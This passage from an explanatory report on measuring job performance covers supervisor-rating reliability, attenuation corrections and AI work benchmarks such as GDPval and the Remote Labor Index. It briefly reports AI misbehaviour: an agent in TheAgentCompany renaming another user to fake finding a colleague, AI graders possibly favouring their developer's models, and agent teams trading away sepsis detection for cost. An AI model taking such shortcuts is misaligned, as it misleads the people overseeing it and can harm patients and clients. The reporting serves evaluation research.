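Bosses, peers and subordinates may also see different sides of a manager. Hoffman, Lance and colleagues (2010), in *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All*, argued that the statistical model Scullen and colleagues used attributes to performance some of the variance in ratings that comes from a view shared by raters at the same level. They fitted a different model to two large data sets and, on average, attributed 55 percent of the variance to the individual rater, 22 percent to this shared view, 7 percent to particular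 aspects of performance and 3.5 percent to general performance.

In one of the data sets, general and specific performance together accounted for 12 percent of the variance in bosses' ratings, and the bosses' shared view accounted for another 30 percent. Two bosses' ratings of the same aspect would therefore correlate about 0.42, but less than a third of that agreement would reflect something that peers and subordinates also saw. The rest might reflect insight that only bosses have, or a prejudice common among them.

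The exact percentages should not be applied to insurance agents. They come from ratings of managers, about whom supervisors agree less, and those ratings cover separate aspects of performance, while the figures of 0.52 and 0.65 are for overall performance. The two teams' estimates of how much variance general performance explains also differ widely, because the estimate depends on the statistical model, but both teams found that the individual rater accounted for more than half of the variance in ratings.

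Jackson and colleagues obtained a similar result with supervisors alone. They studied 392 managers at a British manufacturer and 342 at other firms, including banks and retailers. The supervisors in both samples were trained, and those in the second had to pass a test before rating anyone. Even so, differences between supervisors made up around half of the variance in the manufacturer's overall scores, which combined about two supervisors' ratings. That share would have been larger if each score had come from a single supervisor.

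The forms listed separate skills, such as teamwork and customer focus, but these distinctions explained less than 3 percent of the variance in overall scores. This makes it hard to follow Dunnette's advice to study each aspect of job success separately. An insurer can have managers rate honesty and sales skill on separate scales, but they may give nearly the same score on both. Halo is one possible reason. Jackson and colleagues suggest that busy managers may also save time by giving similar marks throughout the form. Or people who are good at one part of their job may tend to be good at the others, as Viswesvaran and Ones argue.

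### Whether disagreement counts as error

Psychologists who test hiring methods have to decide what to do about all this disagreement. To undo the weakening effect of random error on a hiring test's correlation with ratings, they often divide by the square root of the ratings' reliability, which they call correcting for attenuation:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of the ratings)

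Suppose an insurer's reasoning test correlates 0.30 with managers' ratings. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.52, the correlation corrected for error in the ratings is 0.30 ÷ √0.52, or about 0.42. With a reliability of 0.65, it is about 0.37. The higher reliability means the managers' ratings are more consistent, but it makes the test look less useful, because less of the gap between test scores and ratings can be attributed to error in the ratings.

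The correction makes sense only if disagreement between raters is error. Murphy and DeShon (2000) argued in *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings* that differences between raters are systematic and have causes, so researchers should not treat them as random noise. If one manager sees an agent calm angry clients and another sees the same agent lose paperwork, both may be right, and discarding their disagreement would lose information about the agent. But raters can also agree for bad reasons, such as a rumour that both have heard. Murphy and DeShon concluded that an interrater correlation can be higher or lower than the true reliability.

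Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones (2000), in *Reliability is not validity and validity is not reliability*, replied that interrater correlations do measure reliability, and that whether the ratings reflect job performance is a separate question about validity. They also warned that the argument against them would rule out the traditional models of measurement for other measures in the field as well as for ratings. In *Progress in psychometrics* (2000), Murphy and DeShon answered that the sharp separation between reliability and validity had once been mainstream, but that the study of measurement had moved beyond it. They wanted models of measurement error to be based on an account of how raters produce their scores.

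Part of this disagreement goes away once the employer specifies what it wants to know. If the insurer wants to predict what another manager would think of an agent, the interrater correlation is the right figure. If it wants to know whether the present manager will hold the same opinion next month, the correlation between that manager's own ratings is more useful. A job-equivalence definition requires knowing how closely the rating follows the agent's actual performance, and neither figure measures that. Murphy and DeShon are more convincing on that point, although they don't provide a way to tell how much of the disagreement between raters is information.

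Jackson and colleagues tried to estimate how much of the systematic difference between supervisors was information, using research on assessment centres, where trained observers watch candidates perform several work exercises. In that research, 34 to 38 percent of the variance in ratings reflected real differences in how candidates did from one exercise to another, and the researchers assumed that a similar share applied to supervisors. In the manufacturer's sample, the managers' general standing accounted for 49.7 percent of the variance in overall scores and the supervisors for 49.9 percent. Counting 38 percent of the supervisors' part as information adds 19 points, which raises the reliability from 0.50 to 0.69. The assumption is loose, because assessment centres use exercises designed to differ from each other, and the reliability estimate depends heavily on this share, which nobody has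 measured directly.

*Corrections for Criterion Reliability in Validity Generalization* (LeBreton, Scherer and James, 2014) renewed the dispute by criticizing the use of very low reliabilities in corrections. Researchers had once thought that a hiring test could explain at most about 16 percent of the variance in job performance, but many recent studies put the figure for a single test between 16 and 36 percent. LeBreton and colleagues attributed much of this apparent progress to the correction. When they applied the usual corrections to several predictors at once, the predictors together seemed to explain a suspiciously large share of the variance in performance.

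For example, suppose four uncorrelated tests each correlate 0.35 with managers' ratings. Together they explain 49 percent of the variance in the ratings. If we correct for a rating reliability of 0.52, they appear to explain 94 percent of the variance in performance, which leaves almost nothing for effort, health, training or a good manager.

Winny Shen and colleagues replied that 0.52 was still the best estimate to use, and other defenders noted that separate European studies had produced the same average. These replies fairly answered the charge that 0.52 was dubious, though newer research has since raised the figure. They don't settle whether the remaining disagreement is error. Foster, Steel and colleagues (2024), in *Selection tests work better than we think they do*, would correct much more heavily because they attribute only about a quarter of the variance in ratings to the person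 rated. Dividing by √0.25 would turn the insurer's 0.30 into 0.60. The same test and ratings can give 0.37, 0.42 or 0.60, depending on how much of the rating the researcher regards as error.

### What more raters can and cannot fix

An employer that doesn't trust one manager's opinion can ask several managers and average their ratings. Suppose a share *r* of the variance in each rating is common to all the raters and the rest, 1 − *r*, is peculiar to one rater. Averaging *k* raters leaves the common part as it was but divides the peculiar part by *k*, because one manager's quirks partly cancel another's. The reliability of the average is the common part divided by the total, which simplifies to the Spearman-Brown formula:

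reliability of the average of *k* raters = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With three raters, a starting reliability of 0.52 rises to 1.56 ÷ 2.04, or about 0.76, and a starting reliability of 0.65 rises to about 0.85. The table extends the calculation to managerial and other jobs and shows how many raters it would take to reach 0.90, a high standard that an employer might want for decisions about individuals.

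| Estimate for one rater | Reliability with three raters | Raters needed for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 (Viswesvaran and colleagues) | 0.76 | 9 |
| 0.57 (managerial jobs, Zhou and colleagues) | 0.80 | 7 |
| 0.65 (Speer and colleagues; Zhou and colleagues, all jobs) | 0.85 | 5 |
| 0.68 (non-managerial jobs, Zhou and colleagues) | 0.86 | 5 |

Few employees have five bosses who know their work well, let alone nine. An insurer could add managers from other departments, but they would have seen less of the agent's work, and the formula assumes that each new rater is as good as the first. It also assumes that raters form their opinions independently. If the branch manager tells colleagues that an agent is careless before they rate the agent, their ratings just repeat the manager's opinion.

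Averaging also can't remove a bias that raters share. In the data set where Hoffman and colleagues attributed 12 percent of the variance in bosses' ratings to performance and 30 percent to the bosses' common view, the average of ten bosses' ratings would have a reliability of about 0.88, which is very good by most standards. But about 63 percent of the variance in that average would come from the bosses' common view, and only 25 percent from performance that raters at other levels also recognised.

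That common view need not be a bias. In *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space*, Lance and colleagues argue that raters at different levels see the same person from different and perhaps equally valid perspectives. A boss may know that an agent's paperwork causes trouble at head office, while the junior staff know the same agent spends hours training them. Asking people at several levels would capture both facts, but would not remove a prejudice found at every level.

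Managers who rate an AI agent alongside human ones will usually know which is which. Suppose they all believe that AI gives shallow advice, and each rates it half a point lower than its work deserves. Their average rating will also be half a point too low, however many managers are included. A shared bias in favor of AI would raise the average in the same way. The interrater correlation does not reveal a shared bias, and it may even rise because the managers agree more closely about where the AI ranks.

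## How experts and AI graders judge AI work

A branch manager rates agents they know by name, and may like some more than others. People who test AI can avoid this problem by giving an AI and a professional the same assignment, taking the names off the results, and asking an expert who has never met the professional which piece of work is better. GDPval, which OpenAI released in 2025, works this way. In the Remote Labor Index, released the same year, graders also compare an AI's work with a person's, but they know which is which.

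### How experts grade GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which experienced professionals wrote from their own work. Each task has a request, the deliverable a professional produced, and often reference files. In one task, which appears in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a sound technician for a touring band has to draw a one-page stage plan showing every microphone, amplifier and loudspeaker. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

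Experts graded AI work on 220 of these tasks, five from each occupation. For the launch scores, they worked as follows:

1. A model attempted the task three times.
2. For each attempt, a professional from the same occupation received the request, the reference files and two unlabelled deliverables, one from the model and one from the human expert.
3. The professional decided which was better, or called a tie, and explained why in writing. This took more than an hour on average.
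4. Two other professionals judged the same attempt, which made nine comparisons per task.

Each model therefore needed 1,980 comparisons, or about a year of one person's full-time work.

The result is a win rate, which depends on whether ties count. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the scores, lists wins alone and wins plus ties separately. At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 percent of comparisons. Even 50 percent on that measure would not mean that a model was as good as the experts, because it could win 40 percent of comparisons, tie 10 percent and lose 50 percent.

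Experts rewarded appearance as well as accuracy. Opus 4.1 did well on layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares until Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a prompt that made it check its files, which raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. Some of that gain counts as job success, because a customer could fairly complain about an insurance proposal covered in black squares. But if an expert prefers the neater of two proposals and overlooks its wrong premium, layout has contaminated the criterion.

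The blinding was also imperfect. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the filenames but left the style and content alone, since editing them would have changed the work they were testing. Graders could sometimes have recognised the AI's work and let their opinion of AI, good or bad, affect their verdict. Asking them after each verdict to guess which deliverable came from the AI would show how often they can tell.

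### How graders judge the Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers as samples of past work. One project is to redesign an engagement ring around a differently cut stone, and another is to animate a one-minute advertisement for a tree-care company. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours.

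The grader reads the client's brief, looks at the freelancer's deliverable and then examines the AI's. The AI passes if its work meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it. Graders separately record whether the AI's work is better overall than the freelancer's. Three people judge each deliverable and the majority decides. The AI's automation rate is the share of projects it passes.

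Work can pass this standard despite small differences in polish. An AI's proposal slightly duller than the human's would probably lose in GDPval, but it could pass here if it did everything the client asked for.

Graders may look harder for faults in the AI's work because the human's work is labeled. Their training also includes a list of common AI failures, such as unreadable text in images, which helps them find real faults quickly. Graders take an average of 11.4 minutes to reach a verdict. To keep the comparison fair, Mazeika and colleagues told graders to excuse minor flaws in the AI's work if the human's had similar ones.

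They also checked every deliverable that graders had passed. To look for work that graders had wrongly failed, they examined 50 randomly chosen comparisons and found no such mistakes. With a sample that small, the error rate could still be as high as 5.8 percent, more than twice the best automation rate at launch.

That rate was 2.5 percent in October 2025, for an agent called Manus. In July 2026 the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported 16.1 percent for Claude Fable 5. That figure covered only 218 of the 240 projects, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

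By this measure, the best AI now does about two projects in five at least as well as the freelancer did. Better models probably explain only part of the rise, because Fable 5 could spend up to 24 hours and $150 on a project, whereas the agents at launch spent $2.34 on average.

### How much of the agreement is chance

Before relying on an expert's verdict, we need to know whether another expert would have given the same one. Patwardhan and colleagues score a verdict as 1 if the expert prefers the model's work, 0 if the expert prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. They then compare two experts who judged the same deliverable:

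agreement = 1 − |one expert's score − the other expert's score|

If both graders prefer the human's work, their agreement is 1. If one prefers the human's work and the other calls a tie, their agreement is 0.5, and if they prefer different deliverables, it is 0. Agreement between experts averaged 70.8 percent.

This is rater agreement rather than interrater reliability, so some of it would occur by chance. Suppose two experts ignore the work and grade the model at random, each giving it a win 40 percent of the time, a tie 10 percent and a loss 50 percent. They will give opposite verdicts 40 percent of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.5), which lowers their average agreement by 0.40. In another 18 percent of cases (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), only one of them will call a tie, which lowers it by a further 0.09. Their average agreement will be 51 percent.

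A standard correction shows how far the real experts improved on this:

chance-corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

With these figures, agreement corrected for chance is (0.708 − 0.51) ÷ 0.49, or about 0.40, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.52 or 0.65 for supervisors' ratings, because those are correlations and the tasks differ. Supervisors compare employees who may be far apart in ability, while a GDPval expert may have to choose between two good pieces of work.

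Graders agree more often by chance when one verdict is much more common than the others, as it was for the two managers who marked 90 percent of agents satisfactory at random. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement for the weakest models. Their explanation, that experts can more easily tell these models' work from a human's, is plausible. But weak models lose most of their comparisons, so agreement about them would have been higher even if the experts had been guessing.

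The same caution applies to the Remote Labor Index, where Mazeika and colleagues report that graders agreed 94.4 percent of the time. Two graders who each passed a random 3 percent of deliverables would agree 94.2 percent of the time. Comparisons between two AI deliverables, where graders could prefer either one or neither, are a better indication of their consistency. Graders agreed on 56.9 percent of these, against 33 percent expected by chance, which gives a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.36.

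At an automation rate of 41.3 percent, two graders would agree by chance about 52 percent of the time, so 94.4 percent agreement would be impressive. But Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI deliverables become more complex.

Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected statistic. Caban selected the papers to cover the main types of failure, so the count doesn't show how common the omission is across the field. The count seems sound, since three AI models that independently classified the same papers mostly agreed with Caban. Caban also found that about 80 percent of the papers used an unsuitable or incomplete statistic or none, but this figure is less certain because it ranged from 60.7 to 84.4 percent depending on who classified the papers.

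Patwardhan and colleagues decided that the usual agreement statistics did not fit GDPval well because its scores have an order, with a tie between a loss and a win. This is a good reason not to use the simplest statistics, which treat every disagreement as equally serious. But Krippendorff's alpha, which they also set aside, can handle ordered scores, as Caban points out, as well as any number of raters and missing ratings.

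Caban suggests an alpha of at least 0.67 for exploratory tests of what an AI can do, and at least 0.80 for tests that will determine whether someone deploys it. The illustrative 0.40 is well below both. The 0.80 threshold is Caban's own proposal rather than an established standard.

### How random error pulls win rates towards parity

Disagreement between experts also affects the win rate. Suppose that every comparison has a right verdict, that ties never occur, and that each expert independently gets the verdict wrong 18 percent of the time. Two experts will then agree on 70.5 percent of comparisons (0.82² + 0.18²), close to the agreement in GDPval.

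Now suppose that a model deserves to win 30 percent of its comparisons. Experts correctly award it 82 percent of those, which adds 24.6 points to its win rate. They also wrongly award it 18 percent of the comparisons it deserves to lose, which adds 12.6 points. Its win rate will appear to be about 37 percent. If *e* is the experts' error rate, then:

observed win rate = true win rate × (1 − *e*) + (1 − true win rate) × *e*

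Experts' grading mistakes push the model's measured win rate up towards 50 percent, or parity with the human expert. The model loses more often than it wins, so experts mistake a loss for a win more often than the reverse.

Adding more tasks does not fix this. With 100,000 tasks, the evaluators would only become very sure of the 37 percent. Adding more graders helps only if the evaluators settle each comparison by majority vote, as in the Remote Labor Index. If they average the separate verdicts instead, the win rate stays at 37 percent however many graders they hire. The table shows the effect for the same illustrative error rate.

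| True win rate | Observed with one grader, or an average of several | Observed with a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 17% |
| 30% | 37% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 63% | 67% |
| 90% | 76% | 83% |

Over enough tasks, random error of this kind moves a model's win rate toward 50 percent but not past it. This makes a weak model look closer to professionals than it is and a strong model's lead look smaller. A win rate clearly above 50 percent is therefore good evidence that experts prefer the AI's work, though that preference could reflect a bias they share.

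Real experts can't all have a constant error rate of 18 percent. If they did, even a model that deserved to lose every comparison would win 18 percent of them, but Patwardhan and colleagues report a win rate of only 12.5 percent for GPT-4o. Experts probably make fewer mistakes when one deliverable is much worse than the other. Their errors would then pull the win rate towards parity less for a model whose work is usually poor than for one whose work is similar in quality to the human's.

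Patwardhan and colleagues also had other experts regrade comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. The experts most often rated its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29 percent of their ratings were bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3 percent that were catastrophic, a category that covered errors such as insulting a customer or recommending fraud. But in 23 percent of the ratings, the experts preferred GPT-5's work, contradicting the original verdict.

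The experts regraded only GPT-5's losses, and they would probably have reversed some of its wins too, so the 23 percent reversal rate does not mean that GPT-5 deserved to win 23 percent of the comparisons it lost. In the illustration with a true win rate of 30 percent, a second expert reverses 23.5 percent of the model's losses, almost exactly the share in GDPval, but also 40 percent of its wins. The model in that illustration deserved to win fewer than 9 percent of the comparisons it lost.

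All these calculations assume that a right verdict exists. Suppose two experienced insurance agents compare two letters advising a family on its coverage, one more thorough and the other easier to understand. The agents could prefer different letters without either being mistaken. Murphy and DeShon made a similar point about supervisors. If differences in values explain all the disagreement, the observed 37 percent needs no correction, because it is how often a randomly chosen expert would prefer the AI's work.

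The experts' written reasons could help separate disagreements caused by an error, such as one agent missing a wrong premium, from those caused by taste, such as one agent liking shorter letters.

### What happens when AI does the grading

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so OpenAI also built an AI grader based on GPT-5. It agreed with human experts 65.7 percent of the time, about 5 percentage points less than experts agreed with each other. Much of the agreement in both cases would be expected by chance. Assuming the same illustrative mix of wins, ties and losses, chance-corrected agreement is about 0.40 between experts and 0.30 between an expert and the AI grader.

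The AI grader agreed with experts less when it judged capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models often favour their own answers. If that is the reason, the criterion is contaminated, because a model's score depends partly on who built the grader. But weaker agreement does not prove favouritism, since a grader that was too hard on OpenAI's models would also disagree with the experts. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human graders. They left out 12 of the 220 tasks, including some that needed internet access, because the AI grader could not judge them reliably.

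The Center for AI Safety, which developed the Remote Labor Index with the company Scale AI, found a more serious problem. It built an AI judge that opened the deliverables in real applications and decided whether a client would accept them. It then adjusted the judge until its overall pass rate for four earlier models matched the human graders' 3.3 percent. When the judge assessed two newer models, it passed far too much of their work:

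| Model | Human graders | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models, used for calibration | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Even if the judge passed everything that people passed, it must also have passed at least 11 percent of the Opus 4.8 deliverables that they rejected. The Center thinks the judge, like the AI workers it was judging, had trouble using professional software. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen, which a judge could notice only by opening the 3D model.

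This kind of error is particularly harmful for tracking progress because it grew as the models improved. From the earlier models to Opus 4.8, the automation rate rose about two and a half times when people judged the work and about six times when the AI judge did. A judge calibrated on last year's models may therefore score this year's incorrectly.

The judge did much better at ranking the models, and its order correlated 0.90 with that of the human graders. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) similarly found that rankings from pairwise comparisons strongly agreed with rankings by accuracy on questions with known answers. This result counters the worry that such comparisons mostly reward style, at least for work that has a known right answer, which advice to a family about its insurance often lacks.

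GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, relies entirely on AI graders. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the company replaced its single AI judge with a panel of three in June 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the current judges as GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. Two models do the same task, and a judge picks the better of their submissions, which are labeled A and B in random order. The company counts a tie as half a win for each model and converts the results into Elo ratings, a points system best known from chess.

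Only one of the panel's three members judges each comparison. Dividing the comparisons this way limits how much each judge's preferences affect the ratings, but the other two can't outvote a judge that makes a mistake. For tasks with audio or video, Gemini 3.8 Flash is the only judge.

In November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with a rating of 1,866, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1,856. The margin of error was about 26 points each way, so the order of the top three is uncertain. One of the judges is a model from the company that makes Opus 5.5, but favouritism is unlikely to explain most of its high rating, since the other two models scored almost as high without a judge from their own developers.

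These ratings compare models with each other, so they don't show whether any model performs as well as a professional. In the June version, a rating of about 1,000 corresponded to human experts' work. The current scale instead sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600, so we can't measure Opus 5.5's lead over people by subtracting 1,000 from its rating of 1,866. On the usual Elo scale, Opus 5.5's 266-point lead over DeepSeek's model means judges would prefer Opus 5.5's work about 82 percent of the time.

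A highly ranked model can still fall short of what an employer wants. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. The six included Fable 5.2, which has one of the highest GDPval-AA ratings, at 1,830.

### Where expert grading improves on supervisors' ratings

GDPval's method has clear advantages over asking a supervisor to judge a piece of work. The experts all see the same complete deliverable and compare it directly with a human's, so an expert's strictness or leniency matters less. If a branch manager gives everyone a 2, a good agent looks poor, but an equally strict GDPval expert still has to say which of two proposals is better.

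Hiding the author's name also removes much of the halo effect, because an expert who doesn't know who wrote a proposal can't rate it higher for the author's charm. The expert also doesn't have to work with the author afterwards or worry that a low rating will cost the author a bonus.

If someone doubts a verdict, evaluators can also send the same two files to ten new experts next year. They can have the AI redo the task with no memory of its earlier attempt, whereas an insurer can't repeat an agent's first meeting with a family.

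The experts' advantage is limited to what is in the files. A supervisor may know things that would not appear in the finished proposal, such as that an agent called the family to ask about a missing detail, warned a colleague about an error in the price list, or agreed to take on a difficult client.

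## Work beyond the assigned task

Task performance is psychologists' term for carrying out the formal duties of a job. Contextual performance is behaviour beyond those duties that supports colleagues and the organisation, such as warning a colleague about an error in the price list.

### What job performance includes besides the task

The psychologist Dennis Organ studied much the same behaviour in the 1980s under the name organisational citizenship behaviour. By 1988 he had divided it into altruism, courtesy, conscientiousness, civic virtue and sportsmanship, which includes putting up with small annoyances. QIC-WD's *Organizational Citizenship Behavior* gives examples from the most common questionnaire, which has 24 items. The examples include whether the worker obeys company rules "even when no one is watching" and whether the worker attends optional functions that help the company's image.

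In 1993, Walter Borman and Stephan Motowidlo distinguished task performance from contextual performance. They defined task performance as work that contributes to an organisation's technical core, the process that turns raw materials into products. For an insurer, the technical core is selling policies and paying claims. Contextual performance maintains the social and psychological setting in which people do that work. The textbook chapter *Job Performance* compares task performance to goals in sport and contextual performance to assists.

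John Campbell's 1990 model divides performance into eight components. Two are skill at the tasks of a particular job and skill at tasks that many jobs share. The others are communication, effort, personal discipline, helping colleagues and the team, supervision, and administration. Campbell was also a leading researcher on Project A, the US Army's large study in the 1980s of how to select soldiers and assign them to jobs. The researchers used hands-on tests, written tests, ratings and personnel records to identify five components of a soldier's performance: technical skill, general soldiering skill, effort and leadership, personal discipline, and fitness and military bearing. A test of how well a soldier repairs a radio would measure little of the last three.

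In *The Relative Importance of Task, Citizenship, and Counterproductive Performance to Global Ratings*, Rotundo and Sackett (2002) reviewed these and other models and concluded that job performance has a third domain, counterproductive performance. They defined it as voluntary behaviour that harms the organisation, such as stealing, spreading false rumours or ignoring safety rules. This domain needs its own measure because an agent who is very helpful to colleagues may still falsify expense claims.

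### How much these behaviours count with managers

Rotundo and Sackett then asked 504 managers at 15 organisations to rate imaginary employees. The managers supervised accountants, nurses, administrative assistants, cashiers or machine operators, and each read 34 short profiles of employees in the job they supervised. Every profile combined one task behaviour, one act of citizenship and one counterproductive behaviour. One cashier, for example, rarely made errors with change, always attended store functions and never gossiped. The managers rated each employee's overall performance from 1 to 5, and a regression for each manager showed how much weight they had given to each of the three kinds of behaviour.

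On average, the weights were 0.50 for task performance, 0.29 for citizenship and −0.52 for counterproductive behaviour. An increase of one standard deviation in task performance therefore raised an employee's overall rating by half a standard deviation, and the same increase in counterproductive behaviour lowered it by slightly more.

Managers varied widely around these averages, with weights on task performance ranging from 0.02 to 0.79. Rotundo and Sackett sorted the managers into three groups. The table applies each group's weights to an agent who is one standard deviation above average in both task performance and misconduct, and average in citizenship.

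| What the manager weighted most | Managers | Task | Citizenship | Misconduct | Skilled agent who misbehaves, compared with an average agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 54 | 0.67 | 0.19 | −0.36 | 0.31 higher |
| Task and misconduct about equally | 417 | 0.50 | 0.31 | −0.53 | 0.03 lower |
| Misconduct | 33 | 0.30 | 0.22 | −0.68 | 0.38 lower |

A manager in the first group would prefer the skilled agent to an average one, and a manager in the last group would prefer the average one, even if both managers had seen the same behaviour. These differences weren't explained by where the managers worked, or consistently by their age, sex, education or experience. An insurer that asks whether an AI performs as well as its human agents could therefore get opposite answers from two careful managers who agree on the facts.

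The profiles probably exaggerate how much misconduct affects ordinary ratings, because misconduct varied as much as task performance in them, and serious misconduct is rarer in most offices than it was in the profiles. When Rotundo and Sackett reanalysed the data as though extreme misconduct were rare, the weight on task performance rose and the other two weights fell.

In studies of real employees, supervisors also gave some credit for contextual performance, or work beyond the task, but the studies disagree about how much. Rotundo and Sackett cite a 1994 study by Motowidlo and James Van Scotter in which task performance explained 13 percent of the variance in overall ratings beyond what contextual performance explained, and contextual performance explained 11 percent beyond task performance. In 1999 James Conway found that technical performance had a weight of 0.48, dedication to the job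 0.31 and helpfulness towards others 0.21. Borman and Motowidlo concluded in *Task Performance and Contextual Performance* (1997) that supervisors weight the two kinds of performance about equally, which gives contextual performance more weight than Rotundo and Sackett's managers gave citizenship.

Such credit only shows what supervisors value, and they may just like agreeable people. The performance of whole groups is better evidence. *Job Performance* cites a meta-analysis of 38 studies which found that groups with more citizenship behaviour performed better. Success could cause some of that correlation, since people in a successful group have more time to help each other.

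### Where the job ends

The boundary between task and contextual performance depends on what an employer counts as part of the job. For example, an insurance agent who trains recruits is performing an assigned duty if the insurer's job description includes training them, and doing a favour otherwise.

People in the same office may also disagree about what a job includes. Morrison (1994), in *Role Definitions and Organizational Citizenship Behavior*, studied 317 clerical workers and found that they drew the boundary of the job differently from one another and from their supervisors. Workers were also more likely to do something if they considered it part of the job. A supervisor may therefore praise a worker for going beyond the job when the worker thinks they have only done it.

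Rotundo and Sackett avoided the problem by sorting behaviour by what it contributes. They counted anything that helps produce the good or service as task performance, whether or not it appears in the job description. Under this rule, checking that a price list is current is part of preparing an insurance proposal, even if nobody asked for it.

Evaluators of AI need a similar rule because an AI's job description is often a single written request. Suppose the request is to prepare a proposal from an attached price list that contains an obvious error. One evaluator may think a good agent would report the error, while another may think the AI should get full marks for using the prices it received. Both views are defensible, but the AI's score will depend on which evaluator writes the grading instructions.

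### Whether good workers are good at everything

Measuring contextual performance would matter less if an employer could infer it from skill at the task.

The different kinds of citizenship tend to occur together. *The nature and dimensionality of organizational citizenship behavior* (LePine, Erez and Johnson, 2002) found strong relationships among most of them. *Expanding the Criterion Domain* (Hoffman, Blair and colleagues, 2007) put the average correlation in that meta-analysis at 0.67. It also combined 112 studies and found a correlation of 0.98 between citizenship that helps individuals and citizenship that helps the organisation. It concluded that Organ's five categories are best treated as one.

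After correction for measurement error, citizenship correlated 0.74 with task performance, which means the two share about 55 percent of their variance. A statistical model that treated them as the same thing fitted the data clearly worse than one that separated them, so the two are closely related but distinct.

Some of that correlation may be a halo effect, because the same source provided both ratings in all but five of the studies that had them. Hoffman, Blair and colleagues did not settle how much of the correlation is real.

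In a 2005 meta-analysis, *Is There a General Factor in Ratings of Job Performance?*, Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones tried to separate halo from real differences in overall performance. They reasoned that a manager's halo affects the correlation between that manager's own ratings of honesty and skill, but should not affect the correlation between one manager's rating of honesty and another's rating of skill. They estimated that halo had inflated the correlations between supervisors' ratings of different aspects of performance by about a third. After they removed halo and other measurement error, a general factor still accounted for 60 percent of the variance. This is good evidence that some people are better workers all round, although the method can't remove a prejudice that both managers share.

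In *Interpersonal Facilitation and Job Dedication as Separate Facets of Contextual Performance*, Van Scotter and Motowidlo (1996) had different supervisors rate each aspect of the performance of 975 US Air Force mechanics. They also compared the ratings with questionnaires that 515 of the mechanics had completed about themselves. They could distinguish helpfulness towards others from task performance, but could not distinguish dedication to the job from task performance. They suggested counting the motivation to do one's own tasks well as part of task performance. If they are right, a benchmark that measures whether an AI persists with a long project is already measuring task performance, and its main omission is how the AI treats others.

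Even among people, skill and conduct have partly different sources. Motowidlo and colleagues, in *A Theory of Individual Differences in Task and Contextual Performance*, predict that the two depend on different knowledge, habits and traits. According to *Job Performance*, cognitive ability is more strongly related to task performance, while conscientiousness and other aspects of personality are more strongly related to contextual performance. Developers try to instil honesty and other good conduct in an AI through alignment training, which may not succeed as well as training for skill.

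### What occupational benchmarks test

GDPval leaves out most contextual performance because OpenAI excluded tasks that require communication between people. A grader can give a model credit for mentioning a suspicious price in its proposal, but the model has no colleagues to help. Graders also can't tell from the deliverable alone whether the model made the checks it describes.

Simulated workplaces restore some of the missing setting. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) places an AI agent in a simulated software company with shared files, a code repository and a chat program. Other language models play its colleagues. Many of the benchmark's 175 tasks require the agent to ask these colleagues for information, and the scoring gives partial credit for intermediate steps. In one run, the agent couldn't find the right person in the chat program, so it changed another user's name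 to that person's. An expert who saw only a finished document would not learn of this shortcut.

But the simulated colleagues mostly exist to supply what the agent needs for its assigned task. Asking a colleague for last month's figures is task performance by Borman and Motowidlo's definition, because the agent can't finish the report without those figures. To test contextual performance, the simulation would also need problems that aren't part of any assignment, such as a colleague about to send a client the wrong contract.

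### How responsibility lapses in teams of AI agents

Such problems can arise when several AI agents share a project. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which a manager agent divided the work among eight coder agents. One assignment was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal.

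No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 percent meant treating at least 27 people. Even a program that treated nobody else would cost too much:

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient

The agents therefore had to choose between catching cases and saving money. Teams running Anthropic's Mythos Preview caught a share of the sepsis cases that was 59 percentage points lower than a single agent running the same model. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

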